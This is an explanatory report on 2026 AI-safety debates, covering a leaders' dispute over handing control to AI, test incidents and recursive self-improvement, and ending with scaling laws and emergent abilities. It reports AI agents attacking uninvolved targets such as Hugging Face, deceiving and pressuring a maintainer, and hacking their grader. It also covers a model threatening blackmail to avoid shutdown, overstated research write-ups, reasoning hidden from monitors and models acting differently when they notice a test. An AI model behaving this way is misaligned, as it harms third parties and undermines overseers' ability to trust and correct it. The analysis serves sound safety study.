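Altman's third category became a public dispute in November 2026. Early in the month, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". On 22 November, Wang wrote on X that people should not be okay with a handover. Neither named Anthropic, but three days later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that they were responding to a view common inside that company.

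Some of Mills's evidence comes from anonymous people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions. They told her that some employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The rest of her evidence comes from Amodei's public statements. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI once society has had time to adapt. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific projects and give humans orders, and described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

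Amodei answered within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a long extract from his reply, in which he writes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for more than two thousand years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argues that even if they were right, nobody should trade self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also accused Mills and others of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by the article.

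Amodei's distinction covers most of the remarks that Mills collected, but not all of them. Handing over life-critical decisions sounds much like letting a safer machine drive the car, and an AI that runs a laboratory is not running a country. But an AI that divides up an economy's resources is making decisions that people hold elections about. Amodei offered this only as a possibility, and said the AI's judgement could derive from human values. He did not address his earlier remarks in his reply, as AFP notes in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. His denial also doesn't settle what some of his employees believe. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, and that not all of them think it's good. Ball works for a competitor, but he was describing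 the whole field, not just Anthropic.

Altman and Amodei agree on government but differ over particular decisions. Altman told the bankers that ChatGPT was usually a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he still would not trust it with his medical fate unless a human doctor was involved. Amodei would rather hand such decisions to AI once the evidence is good enough, though he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

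Altman himself has described a harder problem, in which people could hand over one task at a time, each for a good reason, until the tasks add up to something like government. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks doesn't settle when that point is reached. He has set one limit, writing that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but AFP notes that he left open where the boundary lies. He thinks rivals who talk about human control are no clearer, and that they repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while building the same products as everyone else. Musk expects people to end up "like pet Labradors", and has supported technology that connects brains to computers as a way for humans to keep an advantage.

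### Leaders who worry less

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company, was for years the best-known sceptic inside a large lab. In 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." He thought scaling up language models would not produce human-level intelligence because they learned too little about the physical world. He also argued that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone, and pointed out that the smartest people are seldom the ones who seek power. He worried most about concentration of power, because he thought a few companies with closed systems might come to control most of the information people see.

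LeCun's point about domination is a good answer to stories in which a machine wants to rule. It doesn't address what happened in 2026, because an agent with no wish to dominate can still do damage if it pursues a good result and ignores everything else. His doubts about language models also look weaker now that such models carry out research projects.

According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown because he thinks companies already have strong incentives to make their AI safe. He points out that Meta delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. Such incentives work less well when a faulty product harms people other than its customers, and the victim of the summer's most notorious incident was another company.

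### Why loss of control moved up in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that more drastic action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The best-known evidence at the time came from staged tests. In one, Claude threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to keep him from shutting it down.

That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, although the company had nothing to do with their task and nobody had asked them to attack it.

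OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot", and in September Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. Both reasons concern the loss of human control over AI and have little to do with terrorists or dictators.

Amodei worries that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could cause a catastrophe. Because capabilities are growing faster and faster, he fears that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack, often described as the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. The catastrophe Amodei describes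 would therefore be far worse than any cyberattack so far but well short of extinction, though he adds that the damage could keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails.

The argument assumes that the agents were misaligned and did not just misunderstand their instructions. The evidence for this is fairly good. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the grader that scored them. Confusion might explain an attack on the wrong target, but an agent that tries to hack its grader understands that it is being tested.

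Amodei also assumes that more capable agents will be about as misaligned as these were. Pachocki gives a reason to doubt this, because he judges GPT‑6 Astra to be significantly better aligned than an earlier model. If each generation improves that much, the agents of 2027 may be much less dangerous than Amodei fears. But Pachocki also warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence. And one group of misaligned agents at one careless developer would be enough to cause the harm Amodei fears. He writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

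The timeline of 6 to 12 months is the least certain part. Pachocki agrees that agents will soon be able to get into almost anything, but he describes the coming jumps as happening over the next few years. If someone attacked the entire internet, defenders would also have strong models of their own, and Pachocki sees a narrow window in which to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. How bad 2027 gets therefore depends partly on how much of that work people finish in time. Amodei presents the date as a worry, not a prediction, and it is reasonable to plan for it even if one thinks it unlikely.

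### Why training hasn't solved the problem

Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment helps explain what went wrong in the attack. An agent can try very hard to succeed and still lack the principles that would make a decent person stop. He sees the main difficulty as generalization, meaning whether a model applies what it learned in training to situations it didn't meet there. Smarter models meet such situations more often because they are given harder, less familiar work and increasingly deal with other AIs as well as people.

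Both of developers' main ways of training for alignment have trouble here. One is to reward models for following a written specification, which is brittle in situations that training didn't cover. Pachocki's example is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents respected the limit on manipulating people but broke other limits that were just as much in the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

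The other method steers the model towards behaving like the honest and considerate characters in its pretraining data. Later training on very hard objectives can undo this, and Pachocki thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

These weaknesses make a simple remedy unlikely. More reinforcement learning might cover more situations, but if much of it rewards success on very hard tasks, it could also weaken the good character that the model got from pretraining. Pachocki adds that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization and probably won't get one soon without help from stronger AI. For now, he thinks the ability to check whether alignment has worked is arguably more important than the training methods.

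For such checks, OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the model's written reasoning, which it avoids rewarding or punishing so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki trusts this less than he used to, because reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that training has to supervise, and because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on his essay, calls this loss of visibility "alarming". Pachocki is more hopeful that researchers can restore visibility, partly by training monitors that look directly at activity inside the network.

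### Were the testers simply careless?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. It published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month.

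A sceptic can blame both incidents on bad testing. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking, so it should not have been surprised when a model so good at hacking broke into something outside the test. On this reading, the lesson is that tests need better containment and supervision, and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have long known how to learn such lessons. The incidents would also reveal little about the products people use every day, where the safeguards are on.

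Poor containment explains how the agents were able to reach a real target, but not why they attacked one. When the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often, so it is hard to argue that the model thought everything was a game. When they asked the model about it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Pachocki's value alignment is supposed to prevent this kind of failure, in which a model can say that an action is wrong and still take it.

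Amodei replies to the charge of carelessness that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, since milder versions have happened elsewhere. The sceptic is still right that how often a model attacks with its safeguards off is a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use. But alignment matters most when the other protections fail, and ordinary users are also careless and connect agents to the internet because that makes the agents useful.

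The newer Claude models the institute tested attacked less often than Mythos 5 did. They also stated more often that they were being tested, so the result can't show how much of the improvement would last if a model believed it was unobserved.

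## Why does AI that builds AI worry them?

Amodei's other reason for wanting to slow down, besides the attack on Hugging Face, was recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The leading labs already have a partial form of RSI, in which people direct the research and AI does more and more of the labor. No lab has reached full RSI, in which an AI would design, train and test its successor with no human involved, and the successor would then do the same.

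### How the loop works

Researchers improve a model mostly by running experiments. A researcher suspects that a change to the training method will help, writes code to try it, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares them. Engineers then include the successful changes in the next large training run. Much of the remaining work is writing tests, fixing bugs and keeping the run from crashing.

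AI's first role in building AI was writing code. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Claude at first only suggested code for engineers to copy and paste. In 2025 it began to run code itself, and in 2026 models began to work alone for longer stretches. In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs programmed entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code too. Agents now also launch and monitor some experiments. People still do most of the work of proposing methods worth trying.

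AI development becomes a feedback loop when researchers use the model they have just built to develop the next one. If it writes better code and needs less supervision, they finish their experiments sooner, and the next model arrives earlier or is better than it would have been.

Whether the loop keeps getting faster depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose that building a new model takes 12 months and that each model doubles the speed of research. The next generations then take 6 months, 3 months and so on, so any number of them fit into two years. Some researchers fear this "intelligence explosion". But the easiest improvements usually come first. If each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation still takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the models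 keep improving.

Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to tell which case is real. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

### Why speed is dangerous

Amodei writes that RSI, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He is worried about the people who have to test a model, find out why it misbehaves and correct it. Suppose this takes them three months. If their company finishes a new model once a year, they have time to spare. If it finishes one every two months, they are still studying one model when the next is already in use, and some of what they learn applies to a system the company has replaced.

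Testing could fall behind AI development even without an intelligence explosion. A steady doubling of development speed would be enough if testing didn't speed up as well. Full recursive self-improvement adds a different problem, because the builder would itself be a model whose values might be flawed. It could pass the flaw on to its successors while fewer and fewer people understood the work well enough to notice.

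The usual reply is that AI can also speed up the research that makes AI safe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher, which could work on alignment or on defenses against dangerous agents. Pachocki argued on the same day that the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

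The argument would work if safety research sped up at least as much as everything else, but there is reason to expect it won't. Agents do best on tasks with a clear score, and it is much easier to score whether a training method raises test results than whether a model will behave well when nobody is watching. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace. It also writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and that rapid RSI isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue. Amodei goes further and wants a legal speed limit to prevent full RSI.

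### Why research speeds up less than its parts

If AI makes 80 hours of a 100-hour research project ten times faster, those hours shrink to 8. The other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI speeds up 90 of the hours by the same factor, the project takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

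The tasks that AI can't yet do therefore matter more than its speed at the others. If AI did 80 per cent of the work infinitely fast, the project would go only 5 times faster. Doing 90 per cent of the work at ten times human speed would make it slightly faster still, at about 5.3 times. This is also why the difference between partial and full RSI is so important. As long as one necessary task needs a person, that person's time limits how fast the project can go, and the limit disappears when AI learns the last task.

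The formula only approximates real research. Researchers do more of whatever becomes easier, such as testing ideas that were not worth the effort before, so the gain can be larger than the formula suggests. But experiments also need computing power, and writing code faster does not free up chips that are already in use. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort, and says that computing power may become a more important limit.

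Clark accepts that this could hold the loop back. When a reader of Import AI raised Amdahl's law, Clark replied that the reader might be right and that he had little evidence that AI could produce the rare big insights that change a field. But he thought companies would become faster and need fewer people even if AI improved only at engineering.

### A share of the code is not a share of the research

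According to Anthropic's measurements, Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code that the company's engineers merge into its shared programs. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures could be true even if Claude had replaced little human work. If every engineer had kept typing as much as in 2024 and Claude had written all the extra code, Claude's share would be seven-eighths, or about 88 per cent.

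Writing code is also only one part of the job. Epoch AI divides the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analyzing the results and communicating them. If a hypothetical researcher spends 30 per cent of the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster, the whole week's work goes only about 1.4 times faster. Anthropic itself writes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

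Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. But he had to assume that each line was as good and concise as one written before 2025, which Anthropic doubts. He notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

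Experiments are better evidence than lines of code, but they have been hard to run. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced programmers working on open-source software took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. When some of the same people took part in a later study, AI appeared to make them 18 per cent faster, though the uncertainty range included a small slowdown. Newly recruited programmers were 4 per cent faster. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the later study tended to miss the programmers and tasks that AI helped most. It also warns that people's estimates of their own speed-up are unreliable.

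### What OpenAI measured

The most quoted figure, from OpenAI's September report, is that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Kahn describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI counted all the time agents ran, whether or not they produced anything useful. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below that of human labor, so the figure does show how fast agent use grew.

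The company also announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it also describes as working under human supervision. Neither goal amounts to full RSI.

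To find out how often agents succeed, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether they had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Between February and July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the automated intern still needed a good deal of supervision on a day's work.

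*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The company cautions that some of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers had learned to give agents tasks they are good at, success would have risen even with no change in the models.

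Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Monitoring is tedious and its results are easy to check, while code that serves millions of users has to fit into a large system that a newcomer doesn't know. So even within programming, agents can't speed up a substantial part of the work.

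OpenAI also asked its staff where the ideas came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT‑6 Astra. For GPT‑6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

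*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people in the research organization would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, then agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough estimate based on hypothetical answers, but it suggests a smaller gain than the 3.1 agent-workdays, which sound like a fourfold increase in labor.

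### What METR found inside Anthropic

OpenAI's figures describe how people work but don't show whether its models improve faster as a result. METR tried to answer that question at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* More broadly, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used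 for training did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports as highly uncertain.

Most of this gain came from AI helping people rather than working alone. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but says that it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times.

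Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of its strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Amdahl's law also helps explain the gap between 12 and 2. A researcher can feel much faster at the tasks AI does while the project waits for a computer or a decision. Under this law, progress doubles if AI makes about 56 per cent of the work ten times faster.

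METR gives two reasons it may have overstated the change. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder ones. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument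 is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also make it.

METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

### What agents can't do alone

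Tests by outsiders look much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The chosen method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave the problem to models that had never seen the paper that introduced it, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT‑5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their write-ups also overstated what they had achieved, which is a problem, particularly because people may soon not have time to check AI research. Two newer models did better but already knew of the published method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

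This test covers a single invention, and human researchers also fail most of the time when they try to match a successful paper. Epoch picked a method that had worked, and didn't give a group of people the same problem and budget to see how many would succeed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional money for computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

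The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, often for the same faults the human reviewers found later, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the flawed design.

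A second run on one of the papers, using GPT‑5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a tiny sample, and reviewers who have spent months on a question may prefer their own answer, especially when they know the other came from an AI. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and published most of the material so that other experts can judge it.

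Labs have released stronger models since these tests. However, when Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT‑6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

These results are compatible with those from inside the labs. A company can double its speed with agents that write code and watch experiments while people make the decisions. In the outside tests, the agents worked without people, and they went wrong mostly in judging what to try next, when to start over and whether a result meant anything.

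### Is Amodei right about the speed-up?

In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, primarily because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. METR's findings support the cause he gives and, for Anthropic, the size of the change, but the date is harder to confirm. METR measured the speed-up from October 2025, and the models that show it most clearly finished training between July and October 2026 and are still unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. When Amodei wrote, he could see internal models that were not available to his readers.

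There is less evidence for his claim that this is starting to happen across the industry. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17 per cent higher, far from a doubling. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap, so a speed-up in the later months would raise both figures. Still, OpenAI's researchers used agents far more in October than in May, and the index shows little sign yet of a similarly large effect on the company's models.

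Naam objects more generally to benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents can finish with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts and extrapolations of METR's benchmark results had implied. His criticism also applies to the Anthropic finding, which depends on tests that a computer can score. But success at work is an imperfect measure too. People give better agents harder jobs, so a success rate can stay flat while ability grows. METR has tested public models on skills that matter for AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those skills are also getting harder to measure.

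Pachocki goes further than Amodei by expecting progress to keep its present speed until AI drives its own development. The published evidence makes the steady speed plausible for the next year or so, but it is weaker on AI driving its own development. Researchers at his company still credit people with nearly all the central ideas, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at the kind of judgment that driving research would require. No one can tell from a rise in two-to-four-hour tasks when agents will learn to recognize a dead end.

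People's advantage may not last, though. One OpenAI pretraining researcher told the company that he thought he was better than AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would stay true for long. Pachocki thinks the main challenge is reaching automated research in a way that keeps people involved in the improvements that follow, rather than reaching it at all.

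## What can developers predict about a new model before they train it?

Developers can forecast a large model's average error in predicting text quite accurately before they train it. They are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do, and worse still at forecasting how it will behave when it has a choice. That is why Amodei can describe AI progress as smooth while Pachocki describes his company's largest training runs as experiments.

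### The scaling law

Developers call this average error the loss. It falls as a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that go into training, and in its simplest form it is

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants. Developers find a and b by training several small models and fitting the formula to the results.

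If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) as much computing power. If the loss starts at 2.0, the first tenfold increase lowers it to about 1.78, which means that the probability the model typically gives to the right next word rises from about 13.5 to about 17 per cent. This small gain is an average over every kind of text in the data, and predictions improve far more for some kinds than for others.

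Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led a 2020 study that fitted such formulas to language models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, including Amodei, Kaplan and Clark, reported that the results deviate only slightly from a simple fit over several factors of ten. They compared model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because adding more of one does little good if another runs short.

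The scaling law describes a pattern in past training runs, so a developer who extrapolates it is betting that the pattern will continue. The bet is attractive because a company can estimate the loss of a very expensive model from a few cheap ones, and because larger models do better on average across many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. They expect this to drive the models' rapid development even though nobody can predict exactly what the models will do.

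### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

The best-known public forecast of this kind was for GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained small models with the same methods, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It fitted a scaling law to their losses, including a constant for the error that no amount of computing power can remove, since some words are impossible to guess. The researchers made the forecast shortly after the main training run started, without using any partial results from it. The finished model's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data, was very close to the forecast.

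OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. The forecast was based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

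The 15 omitted problems matter more than that one miss. The method needs a pass rate for each small model, and very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. It works for abilities that small models already have to some degree, but not for those they lack altogether, which are the ones a safety team would most want to know about.

OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction. On Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The published forecasts did not include the result that made headlines, GPT-4's score in the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before future large training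 runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

Forecasting has since become harder in one respect, because much of a new model's ability now comes from the stages after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work, that such training can change a model's results substantially with no change in the computing power spent on pretraining. In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, told Amodei that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same pattern there as in pretraining. He said scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points. Anthropic may well have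 good data on this, but outsiders can't test the claim without seeing the curves.

### Why a smooth curve hides the individual tasks

Suppose that one word in every 100,000 of a model's training text is the answer to a sum. If a larger model learns to predict these words perfectly, cutting its average penalty on them from 5 to 0, its average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.00005. A developer watching the loss would not notice that the model had learned to add.

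Larger versions of GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of the first ChatGPT, were much better at three-digit addition than smaller ones. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, a version with 13 billion did so 8 per cent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues, who collected this and similar cases, compare predicting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day, and a single task is like a particular day because it is a tiny part of everything a model can produce.

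Models don't improve at every task as they get larger. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes some tasks where performance improves steadily, some where it levels off and some where it gets worse, while the overall loss follows a smooth curve. Research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found that even two models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on particular tasks.

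### Are the sudden jumps real?

Most people know these jumps as emergent abilities, a name from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by simply extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, a model does no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

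One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault, and suggested trying a different kind of model. But Google later scaled up a similar model, called PaLM, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without any major change of design, which showed that the earlier models had been too small.

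In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in ability come mostly from the way researchers score answers. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the model's answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question the highest probability. Under both, a model that is nearly right scores the same as one that is far off.

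A ten-step task shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and the grader gives no partial credit. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 per step completes the whole task 11 per cent of the time, because 0.8^10 is about 0.11. The success rate rises to 35 per cent at an accuracy of 0.9, 60 per cent at 0.95, and 90 per cent at 0.99. Over the same range, the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.9 out of 10.

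Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 and its variants multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave partial credit for close answers, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. They also found that some models scored zero only because the tests were too short. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will most likely score zero on a thousand questions. When they added more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

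Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual progress, and found that on six of their tasks the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they called this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer rather than carry out a long calculation. In response, Schaeffer and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tasks where a Google model seemed to jump, the jump disappeared when they scored the probability the model assigned to the right answer instead of whether it ranked that answer first.

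The ten-step example explains why a small improvement can look like a new ability, and the effect is stronger for longer tasks. With 100 steps, raising the accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the success rate from 37 to 90 per cent. This explanation doesn't show that the jump is harmless, because someone who hires a model to do a job, or fears that a criminal will use one, cares whether it finishes the task. Developers also can't use the formula to predict when accuracy per step will reach 0.99. The formula assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will finish more often than the formula implies.

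### What researchers have found since 2025

Newer experiments have found jumps that remain under finer scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers they started from, yet they fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

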